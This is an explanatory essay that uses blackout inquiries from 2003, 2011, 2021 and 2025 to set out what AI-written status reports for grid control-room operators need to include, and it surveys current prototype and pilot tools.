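# What blackout inquiries teach about AI status reports for grid operators

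## How control rooms learn the state of the grid, and where AI now reports it

A grid control room is where a power company or a regional body runs its part of the high-voltage network, day and night. Its operators cannot see the network directly, so they rely on status reports. These are displays, alarm lists and lines of text that show which power lines are in service, how much power each one carries and whether voltages are within limits. If the reports are wrong or stop arriving, a grid can come close to collapse while its operators believe it is running normally. In the past few years, laboratories and software companies have begun to build tools in which a language model, an AI system that produces text, writes or selects part of what the operator reads. These AI status reports depend on a long chain of older systems, and some of the problems that can affect the reports begin in those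 systems.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is the fullest public account of the chain and of a day when it failed. The American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered the inquiry the day after the blackout.

Generators have to produce power at the instant customers draw it. Operators can't easily steer that power, because current divides among all the available paths from generators to customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). When one line drops out, its power moves at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, lengthen and sag towards whatever is underneath. Each line therefore has a normal rating, and often a higher emergency rating for limited periods.

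Operators plan one failure ahead. A grid is N-1 secure if it can lose any one important component, such as a line, transformer or generator, without breaching a limit. The industry body that wrote the operating standards, NERC (then the North American Electric Reliability Council), required grids to be N-1 secure at all times. After a loss, operators had to work out the new worst case and make the grid N-1 secure again within 30 minutes. A grid that is no longer N-1 secure can still look healthy, with every line within its rating.

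If the next component then fails, the failure can spread. Automatic devices called protective relays, at the ends of each line, open the line's breakers when they detect high current and low voltage. This is called tripping the line, and it protects equipment from short circuits. But a heavy overload can produce the same readings as a short circuit. When one line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays can then trip them too, widening the area of failure. This is a cascade, and according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, no human intervention can stop one that has started.

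Two levels of organisation share the job of preventing it. A grid operator (called a "control area" in 2003, when North America had about 140) balances generation and demand in its own territory and is primarily responsible for keeping it N-1 secure. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and oversees the grid operators within it. In northern Ohio the grid operator was FirstEnergy, and its coordinator was MISO, the Midwest Independent System Operator, which covered 37 control areas. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the territory just to the south under a different coordinator, PJM, so the boundary between the two coordinators ran through the part of Ohio where the trouble began.

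### From the substation to the screen

A remote terminal unit in a substation at the end of, for example, a 345-kilovolt (kV) line collects readings of the line's power flow and voltage and whether the breakers are open or closed. A master station at the control centre polls the unit over a telephone line or radio link. In 2003 the polling cycle ran from a few seconds to several minutes, depending on the system. The terminal units, links and master station make up SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries commands from the control centre to the substations.

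The master station passes the value to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software. From there, one path leads straight to the screen, where the number appears beside a line on a diagram. FirstEnergy's screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds.

Another branch leads to the alarm processor, which compares each incoming value with a limit or an expected state. A status alarm marks a change of condition, such as the opening of a breaker that should be closed. A limit alarm marks a quantity that has gone too high or too low, such as the flow on the line or the voltage at its end. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compares them to the lights on a car's dashboard, where "door open" is a status alarm and "low fuel" is a limit alarm. Nobody can watch every value at once, so operators rely heavily on this program to show them where to look. Without it, they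 would have to page through many separate displays repeatedly.

The value also goes to the state estimator. SCADA measures only some points on the network, and its readings never agree perfectly. The state estimator fits a model of the whole grid to them. A preliminary program first turns the breaker positions into a map of which lines are connected to which. In the usual textbook method, the estimator then looks for the set of voltages x that makes this sum as small as possible:

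J(x) = Σ [zᵢ − hᵢ(x)]² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading the model predicts at that point if the voltages are x, and σᵢ is the meter's expected error, so accurate meters count for more. The result is a voltage for every junction and a flow for every line, including those without a meter. If the map is wrong, for instance because it shows a tripped line as in service, the measurements don't match the model's predictions. The program either finds no solution or returns one with a large error.

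Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's solution. It removes one component, recalculates the flows, records every limit that would be broken, then puts the component back and removes the next. MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes and its contingency analysis less often. FirstEnergy ran its estimator every half-hour and relied on staff to start contingency analysis by hand when they were unsure of the system's state.

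A status alarm signals that something has changed, and a limit alarm signals that something is out of bounds now. Only contingency analysis shows whether the grid would survive the next failure. So a report written from the alarm list alone, whether by a person or a language model, cannot establish that the grid is N-1 secure, however carefully it covers the alarms.

The same measurement may also reach other control rooms. FirstEnergy's EMS sent its data to MISO and AEP, and kept doing so through the afternoon of the blackout.

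### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The blackout hit an area with an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

It began on a warm afternoon, with fairly high demand for air conditioning and two generating units that normally supported Cleveland already shut down. Voltages were sagging, and from 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator was calling power plants to ask for help raising them. Staff later described these conditions as normal enough for a day of heavy load. Times are in Eastern Daylight Time and come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

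| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator returns a solution with too large an error. Apart from a few manual runs, it and the contingency analysis stay out of effective service until 16:04. |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597-MW generating unit on Lake Erie, trips. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm. |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin 345-kV line touches a tree and trips at 44% of its rating. |
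| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper 345-kV line touches a tree and trips at 88% of its rating. |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton 345-kV line touches a tree and trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating. |
| 15:46 | Only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron might still prevent the blackout, and it may already be too late. |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star 345-kV line trips under heavy overload, and the cascade begins. |
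| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are off line. |

All three lines that hit trees were carrying less than their ratings allowed, so no alarm for excess flow on those lines could have warned operators. The trees had grown too tall, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that excessive sag did not cause the contacts. The first sign of each loss would have been a change in the line's status, but FirstEnergy's alarm processor had stopped working by then.

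At first, the main 345-kV lines still in service after 15:05 stayed within their normal ratings, but FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure. The company did not run a contingency analysis, partly because its operators did not know that a line was out of service. MISO could not warn them, because its own contingency analysis depended on a state estimator that was not solving. An accurate status report would probably have been most useful in the forty minutes or so after 15:05, when operators could still act on a real problem but the loadings on the main lines looked acceptable.

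The loss of the Sammis-Star line was the turning point because it closed the 345-kV path into northern Ohio from the east while demand there was still high. The line's load shifted to lines in neighbouring areas that could not carry it. NERC's investigators judged that the equipment then in place would have had little or no chance of stopping the cascade after that, so they looked for causes only in events before the line tripped at 16:05:57.

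### What counts as a cause

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, its final report of July 2004, uses an unusually strict test for what counts as a cause. The condition had to exist before the blackout started, be necessary for it, and be sufficient for it in combination with the other causes. Nine conditions met this test. Five explain why FirstEnergy's operators did not know the state of their own grid, and one is the failure to keep trees away from the lines. The other three concern the reliability coordinators, which lacked the current data and the procedures to step in.

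NERC put everything else on a separate list of deficiencies, some of them serious. Confused communication inside FirstEnergy's control room made matters worse, but NERC concluded that better communication would not have prevented the blackout, so it is not on the list of causes. FirstEnergy was also running the Cleveland-Akron area close to a voltage collapse, which could have blacked out the region on another day but did not start this blackout.

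Strictly, removing a necessary condition prevents the event, but NERC explains its own wording more softly, saying that the absence of any one cause "could have broken that chain". The strict reading holds for the trees, since the three lines would hardly have failed within about half an hour of each other by chance. It is less certain for the control-room causes. If the computer staff had told the operators that the alarms were dead, the operators could have found the tripped line on their other displays, but it is only a reasonable guess that they would have looked, understood and acted in time.

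For anyone designing a status report, the causes NERC left off the list matter as much as those on it. NERC rejected "the alarm processor failed" and "a tree contacted a power line" as causes. It replaced the first with decisions and omissions: FirstEnergy had nothing that would detect an alarm failure, its computer staff had no formal procedure for telling the operators about one, and nobody fully tested the alarm function after restarting the servers. NERC reasoned that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", whereas an organisation can change how it manages trees.

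A fair objection to this way of assigning causes is that an investigator with hindsight can always imagine one more safeguard that would have helped, so the list of missing safeguards has no natural end. NERC limits this problem, but doesn't remove it, by stopping once it has enough conditions to account for the event. The approach is still the more useful one for a designer. Investigators who applied it to an AI status report could not stop at "the model left out the alarm". They would also have to ask who allowed the model to leave alarms out, who tested it, and what else the operator had to look at.

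### AI reporting tools in late 2026

Most AI in the power industry does work other than reporting the state of the grid. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that results they cannot audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in research, is nevertheless paying for tools that support control-room operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

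The tools that report on the grid fall into three designs, which differ in what stands between the measurements and the prose:

- **Summary design:** the model reads raw alarms and writes prose about them.
- **Query design:** the model turns an operator's question into a database query and explains the result.
- **Solver design:** the model runs grid-analysis programs, such as contingency analysis, and reports what they found.

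The work closest to the summary design is the alarm work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, the Energy Department laboratory formerly known as NREL. It grew out of a broader project, *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an assistant that would combine a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the running grid. The assistant would search procedures, try out actions in the simulation and recommend one. A human operator would make the final decision, partly because the software cannot be held legally accountable. The report's experiment used a small language model to match equipment names in an EMS model with those in a planning model, and did not involve alarms. Simulated power flows from the converted model were close to those from the EMS.

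The alarm tool, SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool), came later. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour as one reason to build it. SEA-IT reads an alarm database and the written operating instructions. It can also call other software to run simulations, so it partly follows the solver design as well. It writes short messages, several of which end in a yes-or-no question. One example in the paper reports overloaded lines and offers to run the power-flow calculation again. Another suggests that the grid may be heading for the first level of energy emergency, and gives reasons and the relevant NERC procedure.

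One of those example messages reports that many substations' lines are down and that no measurements are arriving, then offers to restart the link. "Lines" here perhaps means communication lines, but an operator in a hurry could take it to mean power lines, which would call for a quite different response. The message is a sample on a slide, so it isn't evidence of how the finished tool performs. Still, anyone who has to compress alarms into a sentence will face the same ambiguity.

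By June 2026 the laboratory had a SEA-IT dashboard that used a model on local computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) describes the obstacles to operational use. The grid obeys physical laws while a model's output is probabilistic, extreme events may be missing from the training data, and confidentiality agreements prevent developers from getting real grid data. Utilities also follow security rules that Choi sums up as "No cloud". Neither presentation names a control room that relies on SEA-IT, so the system is best regarded as a prototype.

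The clearest example of the query design is aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). An earlier prototype, described in EPRI's *Control Room of the Future Stage 3 Final Report*, answered questions about a synthetic set of alarms. The current tool keeps alarms, network data and operational data in one large graph database, which stores items and the connections between them. *Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2024) describes how an operator types a question, the language model converts it into a database query, the database returns the matching records, and the model puts them into a short, readable answer with tables and graphics.

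Operators can ask aLLarMa for all voltage alarms, for alarms by the hour, or for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. An expert mode shortens the explanation and leaves out the context that a novice would get. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes a new feature, basic suggested actions, which goes beyond reporting. Anyone can try a public demonstration, parts of which EPRI labels "early stage". Shah, Kelly and Tang, in *aLLarMa*, also report test results from machines that include a consumer-grade workstation. The results suggest that a utility could run the tool without sending data outside, but neither the tests nor the demonstration is live use in a control room.

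EPRI states that operational data is "securely segregated" from the model and that built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented content. The second claim is stronger than the design supports. A database will not invent an alarm, but the model writes the query, and a query that is too narrow will return true records and miss the one that matters. The model also words the answer, so by Singhvi's account the retrieved records do pass through it. Any tool of this kind also answers only when an operator asks, and FirstEnergy's operators did not suspect for well over an hour that they needed to ask anything.

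Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) built an earlier query tool, ChatGrid, which searches a database of grid infrastructure and shows the answer as a picture. According to GlobalSpec's *AI to aid power grid operators*, it worked on synthesised data, so it is also a prototype.

Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind is a solver tool that divides tasks among several AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls other software. One agent schedules generation. Another uses a weather forecast to simulate a hurricane and check where equipment might fail and how outages might spread. The output is a plain-language explanation with recommendations. In Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a developer says that every number and recommendation comes from tested tools and passes a check before the user sees it. The team tried it with several language models on standard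 grid models that power engineers share as test cases, and reports consistently correct results. These results are encouraging but limited, because standard test cases don't include broken data links or lines that someone forgot to mark as out of service.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a rule that a system may report a number only if a trusted program produced it and it passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the system may retry a limited number of times, then must report that it has no valid result. The paper rightly argues that this strictness is needed because a language model writes a wrong figure as confidently as a right one, so an operator cannot tell them apart without rerunning the analysis. Even with sound calculations, the paper's agent for diagnosing contingencies repaired only 17 of 39 cases,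 though it cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3%.

EPRI has its own solver tool, Raphson. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations and writes up the results. Its main users are engineers who study the grid in advance, rather than control room operators.

AI has entered live use first in a related task, handling requests to take equipment out of service. CAISO, the California grid operator, is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. In that role it receives more than 500 new requests a day for generation and another 200 for transmission equipment. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* covered the start of a trial of AI to help with this work. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is now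 in production. This is a vendor's account, since Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the system.

The California system reads outage requests, operating procedures and historical data. One agent writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, processing more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. A third, the closest to a full AI status report, continuously monitors critical outages and alerts staff to reliability concerns. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro does not say that the system reads or summarises the real-time alarm list.

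PJM, one of the two coordinators in the 2003 case, has not gone as far in using AI. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, describes a tool that PJM already uses on applications to connect new power plants. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says AI could also do work closer to operations, such as outage planning and checking how well generators follow instructions, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

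No blackout inquiry is known to have blamed an AI-written summary, but this is little reassurance because so few control rooms have had one to depend on. The case for caution therefore has to rest on a comparison with older reporting tools. Like an alarm processor, a language model can stand between the measurements and a person who has no other quick way to learn the state of the grid, and both are affected by errors in the data they receive. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how they fail. FirstEnergy's alarm processor stopped issuing alarms, while a language model can also produce a statement that the grid is normal when it is not.

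## Choosing the warnings a status report must carry

The specification for an AI status report should start with a list of must-carry warnings, which the model may never omit or reword. Without that list, the operator's only protection against a false all-clear is the model's own choice of what to mention. A false all-clear is a report that describes the grid as normal while a must-carry warning is present or data are missing.

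Blackout inquiries are a good source of warnings for a status report because they record what information people and computers had before the power failed. A warning belongs in the report only if somebody in the industry had the information at the time, which rules out results from the simulations that investigators spend months running afterward. Most of the material comes from three events: the April 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal, the September 2011 blackout of the US Southwest and the January 2021 splitting of the European grid. On all three days, the main readings stayed within their limits until the last few minutes or seconds.

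### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a mild, mostly sunny day. Nearly 60 million people live there, and according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), it took around 17 hours to restore all supplies. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes it as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage and attributes it to several interacting factors.

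Grid voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in every cycle of the alternating current without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line does both, as Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains. Its net production is roughly

Q = bV² − xI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and b and x are fixed properties of the line. When the current falls, the second term shrinks, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. Reactive power also travels badly over long distances, so operators have to correct a high voltage with equipment close to the problem.

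That morning wind and solar plants, most of them in the south-west, supplied about 70% of Spain's generation. Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were supporting the voltage, few of them in the south-west. A unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that another unit replaced it overnight, and that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, then concluded from its security assessments that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

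The first significant voltage swings came at 10:30. At 12:03 an oscillation began, in which voltage, frequency and power rose and fell together at 0.63 cycles a second for about five minutes. Later analysis traced it to the controls of one wind or solar plant. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, at 0.21 cycles a second, as generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Grid operators know this pattern well and had an agreed procedure for it.

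Red Eléctrica reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France, switched off some shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. Bialek shows that all these measures except the last also raised the voltage. The reconnected lines took load off neighbouring lines, lower exports reduced the current across Spain, and the switched-off reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. ENTSO-E's panel judged that the measures damped the oscillations and that the voltage increase was "still within operational range".

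EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is less favourable. It puts the damping during the oscillations close to zero and finds that voltages at several places had already entered the emergency range that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and because they own power plants in Spain, they had an interest in where the fault lay. Red Eléctrica had a member on ENTSO-E's panel and denies any wrongdoing, as PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes. The two accounts may simply label the same voltages differently, since Spain allows an unusually wide range.

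The upper voltage limit on Spain's 400-kV grid is 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish power plants have to stay connected only up to about 435 kV, so a voltage could be within the rules yet almost high enough to disconnect generators. The obvious remaining remedy was to switch in more shunt reactors. About 58% of the country's shunt-reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, but staff had to switch in the rest by hand and ran out of time.

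At 12:32:57 the overvoltage protection on a transformer in Granada cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Each loss reduced the power flowing on the lines and removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. By 12:33:21 all the AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss in Granada.

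Gouverneur gives the last transmission voltages before the first two trips as 417.9 kV in Granada and 434.0, 430.5 and 429.9 kV in Badajoz. All four are below the 435 kV limit, so a summary of these values that read "all values within limits" would have been true even after the cascade had begun. The operator would have learned almost nothing from it, because the limit did not show how close the plants were to disconnecting. In Portugal, a reading of 434 kV would have been 14 kV over the limit.

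Europe's official scale for grid incidents was no more sensitive. A Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), reproduces the part of the panel's report that applies the scale. The scale counted a voltage incident only if the voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value, or 440 kV on this grid, for more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage stayed above that limit for 16 seconds. The oscillations met none of the scale's criteria.

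### What the Spanish operators could not see

The control room could not see some of the disconnections directly, because no control room measures each of the thousands of small solar units that feed local networks. When these units disconnect, the transmission operator sees only more power flowing into the local network, as if customers had switched on more appliances. ENTSO-E had to estimate the losses among units below 1 MW, partly from one inverter company's trip reports. Gouverneur's slides show an estimated 525 MW lost in addition to the three large trips, for a total of about 2.5 GW.

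Operators also could not see the voltage at many of the relevant relays. In Granada, the transformer tripped when the voltage on the transmission side was 17 kV below the limit. EPRI explains that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, where fast changes on the 400-kV side produced overvoltages on the 220-kV side. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so even with a correct voltage reading, operators could not have known exactly when a plant would disconnect.

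Operators could see the oscillations well enough to respond, but the plant behind the 12:03 event could not be identified at the time. A report that relied on SCADA alone might have missed the oscillation. Tracing an oscillation requires more than two readings per cycle, which at 0.63 cycles a second means a reading at least every 0.8 seconds. SCADA usually polls more slowly than that. Phasor measurement units take around 30 readings a second, which is fast enough. A status report therefore needs either their data or a plain statement that it cannot detect fast oscillations.

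### A result that nobody was watching: the US Southwest, 2011

On 8 September 2011 a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a 500-kV line that carried power towards San Diego tripped at 15:27. Eleven minutes later about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico had no electricity. A joint inquiry by the US energy regulator and the reliability body (FERC and NERC, 2012) concluded that operators had not been running the grid N-1 secure, since the loss of a single line should not have caused a blackout like this.

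The line's power moved to a parallel route through the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in south-eastern California. The route included two transformers at the utility's Coachella Valley substation. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, the utility's contingency analysis had shown that losing one transformer would overload the other enough for its relay to disconnect it. The operator was not monitoring the results, the display was not open, and the program's alarms made no sound.

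The ordinary loading figure revealed little about the risk of losing both transformers. Each carried about 125 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or 83% of its normal rating, which puts the rating at about 150 MVA. The relays tripped at 127% of that, or about 191 MVA. If one transformer failed, the other would trip after picking up only about 66 MVA, just over half of the failed transformer's load.

Two minutes before the line failed, the major paths into the area were all below their ratings. The line was at 78% of its rating, the main route into San Diego from the north was at 59%, and San Diego's total imports were at 89%. A summary of those figures would have been accurate but unhelpful, like the Spanish one.

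The contingency result concerned the loss of a transformer, but the actual trigger was the loss of a line in another company's territory. Several companies' studies had failed to show what losing that line would do. Both transformers tripped within 40 seconds of the line's loss. FERC and NERC concluded that the operator could have lessened the effect by reducing the load on the transformers beforehand. A bad contingency result is therefore worth reporting even if the failure it describes looks unlikely, because it can reveal a weakness that other failures would also expose. The utility now requires its operators to keep the results on display at all times.

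### A switch missing from the model: Europe, 2021

Lines in a substation meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins two of them. At 14:04:26 on 8 January 2021, a relay opened the coupler at Ernestinovo in Croatia because too much current was flowing through it. The power shifted to other routes and overloaded them, and within about 20 seconds the continental grid had split in two. Operators rejoined the halves an hour later without any major loss of supply.

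ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) reconstructs what the Croatian operator, HOPS, had on its screens. HOPS's first alarm level for the coupler was 1,536 amperes. Between 12:00 and 13:00 the current fluctuated around that level, setting off more than 50 alarms. Dispatchers checked the forecasts, which showed no further significant change, and decided to keep monitoring.

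The alarms for the coupler's current stopped at 12:56:57 because the current had risen above 1,536 A and stayed there, and the software raised this alarm only when the current crossed that level. For most of the next hour, the current ran at about 1,700 A without a new alarm. An AI summary of "new alarms since 13:00" would have suggested that the coupler had recovered.

HOPS could not rely on its security calculation for this switch either. ENTSO-E found that HOPS's network model treated the two busbars as a single point, so it did not include the coupler and the program could not test the coupler's loss. Dispatchers had examined the line failure they expected to stress the coupler most, and the program found no breach. "No N-1 violation" was correct for the model, but losing the coupler would split the real grid.

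Just after 14:00 the current rose from 1,736 A to 1,931 A in 59 seconds, passing the upper alarm level of 1,920 A. The relay was set to open the coupler once the current had exceeded 2,080 A for five seconds. Staff discussed connecting another line to relieve the coupler, but the coupler opened about three and a half minutes after the alarm, before they could act.

### The warnings and their lead times

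The table lists the information that someone already had in each blackout. Lead times end at the first trip in the final sequence, because operators could do little after that.

| Event | Signal | Who had it | In what form | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia 2025 | Few power stations able to control voltage | Red Eléctrica | Generation schedule | Since the evening before |
| Iberia 2025 | Large, fast voltage swings | Red Eléctrica | Voltage measurements | About 2 hours |
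| Iberia 2025 | Oscillations | Spanish and French operators | Recordings of voltage, frequency and power | 30 and 14 minutes |
| Iberia 2025 | Unused reactors that needed manual switching | Red Eléctrica | Switch positions | Minutes |
| Southwest 2011 | Loss of one transformer would trip another | Imperial Irrigation District | Contingency result on an unopened display, with a silent alarm | 44 minutes |
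| Europe 2021 | Coupler missing from the security calculation | HOPS | Network model | Known long before the day |
| Europe 2021 | Coupler current near or above its first alarm level | HOPS | More than 50 alarms, then silence | Up to 2 hours |
| Europe 2021 | Coupler current first passed its upper alarm level | HOPS | Alarm on screen, with a sound in the remote control centre | 3½ minutes |

Only three of these eight signals appeared as alarms, and only one of those, the coupler's upper alarm, was audible. The other five appeared in schedules, measurements, switch positions and the network model. A language model that reads only the alarm list would have had no access to most of the eight. The 2003 blackout adds two more signals: a main line that was out of service without an alarm, and a state estimator without a usable solution.

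### Five fields for the report

Together the cases point to five pieces of information that "within limits" leaves out.

A status report needs to include the margin to disconnection, which is the distance between the present value and the setting at which automatic equipment will act. This often differs from the distance to the operating limit. The Coachella Valley transformers, for example, had an emergency rating of 110% but tripped at 127%. In Granada, the plant disconnected while the transmission voltage still appeared to be comfortably within limits. The report should therefore also state whether anyone has confirmed the setting. If nobody has, it is more honest to write "disconnection point unknown" than to give a margin calculated from the rulebook.

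A trend field belongs beside it. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) points out that a voltage can remain within formal limits while changing too quickly to be secure. The field should give the direction of change, the recent range and how long the value has been beyond any alarm level. A countdown to disconnection would be riskier. In the minute after 14:00, the current at Ernestinovo was rising fast enough to cover the 160 A between the upper alarm level and the relay setting in 48 seconds, but it then dipped and the coupler held for several times as long.

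A status report that gives the result for the next failure must also list what the analysis did not test. HOPS's analysis found no problems, but its model was incomplete. In the Southwest, several companies' models represented neighbouring networks poorly. In both cases, reporting only "N-1 secure" would have given operators more confidence than the analysis justified.

A warning about the remaining means of control covers which equipment operators can still use, how much it can do and how long it takes. In Spain, "42% of reactor capacity still available" would have sounded reassuring unless followed by "manual switching only". Equipment may also deliver less than its nameplate rating. Several large Spanish generators reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report.

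The last field lists the parts of the grid that nobody is observing, such as small solar units or voltages behind a plant's connection point. It will rarely change from hour to hour, but it shows readers how much of the grid "no problem found" covers.

For the Ernestinovo coupler at 13:30, the fields could have produced this:

> The Ernestinovo 400-kV coupler is carrying about 1,700 A and will open automatically at 2,080 A. It has been above its first alarm level since 12:56. The effect of losing it has not been calculated. Connecting the second Pécs line through the auxiliary busbar could relieve the coupler, but the time needed is not known. The screen updates every 10 seconds, and changes between updates are not observed.

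HOPS had all the information in that entry. The dispatchers considered a trip unlikely and might still have thought so after reading it. But the words "not calculated" would have given them a reason to calculate the effect of losing the coupler by hand while they still had half an hour.

In Spain the likely benefit is smaller. The operators already knew that the voltage was unstable, and by EPRI's count they took more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning to control it. They had also instructed another power station to connect, but it did not do so in time. A report of this kind would have been most useful several hours earlier, when Red Eléctrica was deciding whether it needed another voltage-controlling unit for the day.

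### Hindsight and base rates

All these signals had also appeared on days without a blackout, though they look decisive to someone who knows how the day ended. Spain had abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, 22 April and 24 April 2025 without a blackout, and EPRI found that voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits in earlier years. Agora Energiewende (2026) describes similar episodes in which the margins were just wide enough to avoid a blackout. The Arizona line had tripped as recently as July 2011 without starting a cascade.

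Suppose a signal appears on 50 ordinary days a year and also on the day of the only blackout in 20 years. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Over the 20 years, the signal appears on 1,000 ordinary days and once before a blackout, so the chance that any given appearance precedes a blackout is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

The signal is still informative. With one blackout in twenty years, or about 7,305 days, the chance of a blackout on a day picked at random is about 1 in 7,305, and the signal raises it about sevenfold. But an operator who treated every sighting as an emergency would be wrong about a thousand times for each time they were right, and would soon stop responding. The signal therefore belongs in the report as a standing condition, a line that stays for as long as the condition lasts, with no audible alarm and no call for immediate action.

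The estimate is also very uncertain, because it rests on one blackout. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Hindsight also biases the estimate upward, since the designer would not have noticed the signal if a blackout hadn't followed it.

A low probability doesn't mean that operators should do nothing. If a precaution would reliably prevent the blackout, it is worth taking whenever

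C < p × L

where C is its cost, p is the probability of a blackout and L is the loss that a blackout would cause. With p at one in a thousand, anything that costs less than a thousandth of the loss is worthwhile. Keeping one more voltage-controlling power station running might pass that test, while cutting off a city's customers would not. A standing condition is more useful if the report names a cheap precaution beside it.

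Combinations of signals can justify a stronger response. Suppose unusually few voltage-controlling plants are running on one ordinary day in 20. If this were independent of the first signal, the two would coincide on 50 ordinary days in 20 years, and a blackout would follow about one coincidence in 51. But the two are probably not independent, because sunny spring days tend to bring both. If the second condition held on half of the days with the first signal, a blackout would follow only one coincidence in 501. A designer has to count how often the signals coincide in the utility's own records before turning a combination into an alarm.

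Some warnings should sound an alarm whatever their base rate. Operators have to act on a breach of N-1 security even though most breaches end without a blackout. The same applies to a value that has passed its last alarm level before automatic disconnection. With those exceptions, the cases support this list:

| Must-carry warning | How the report should show it |
|---|---|
| The next failure would breach a limit or trip other equipment | Alarm until the grid is N-1 secure again |
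| A value has passed its last alarm level before disconnection | Alarm, with margin and prepared action |
| A main line, transformer or generator has tripped | Alarm, then standing condition until it returns |
| State estimator or contingency analysis has no valid result | Alarm |
| A value remains beyond its first alarm level | Standing condition, with start time |
| Voltage is swinging fast, or the grid is oscillating | Standing condition; alarm if the swings grow |
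| Few controls remain, or they act slowly | Standing condition; alarm if none can act in time |
| Equipment is missing from the contingency analysis | Standing condition |
| Part of the grid is unobserved | Standing condition |

A list of warnings drawn from past blackouts will lag behind new kinds of failure. Bialek notes that before 2025 engineers saw low voltage as the main danger and paid much less attention to high voltage, so a designer using this method might have left out high voltage. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E panel has since found overvoltage behind a blackout in North Macedonia. Warnings that report how close any value is to its disconnection point give some protection, because the designer doesn't have to guess which quantity will cause the next collapse.

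### Hours, minutes and seconds

In each case a long period of weakness ended in a short collapse. In Spain, voltage swung for two hours, and the blackout came 32 seconds after the first large trip. In the Southwest, a contingency result went unread for 44 minutes, overloads spread for 11 minutes, and the final stage took less than 30 seconds. At Ernestinovo, the current was near or above its first alarm level for two hours. The coupler opened three and a half minutes after the current first passed the upper level, and the separation that followed took about 20 seconds.

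A status report can help most in the hours before a blackout, when operators still have time to start a power station, change the flow of power or ask a neighbouring grid operator for help. A warning about an ongoing condition can prompt them to act.

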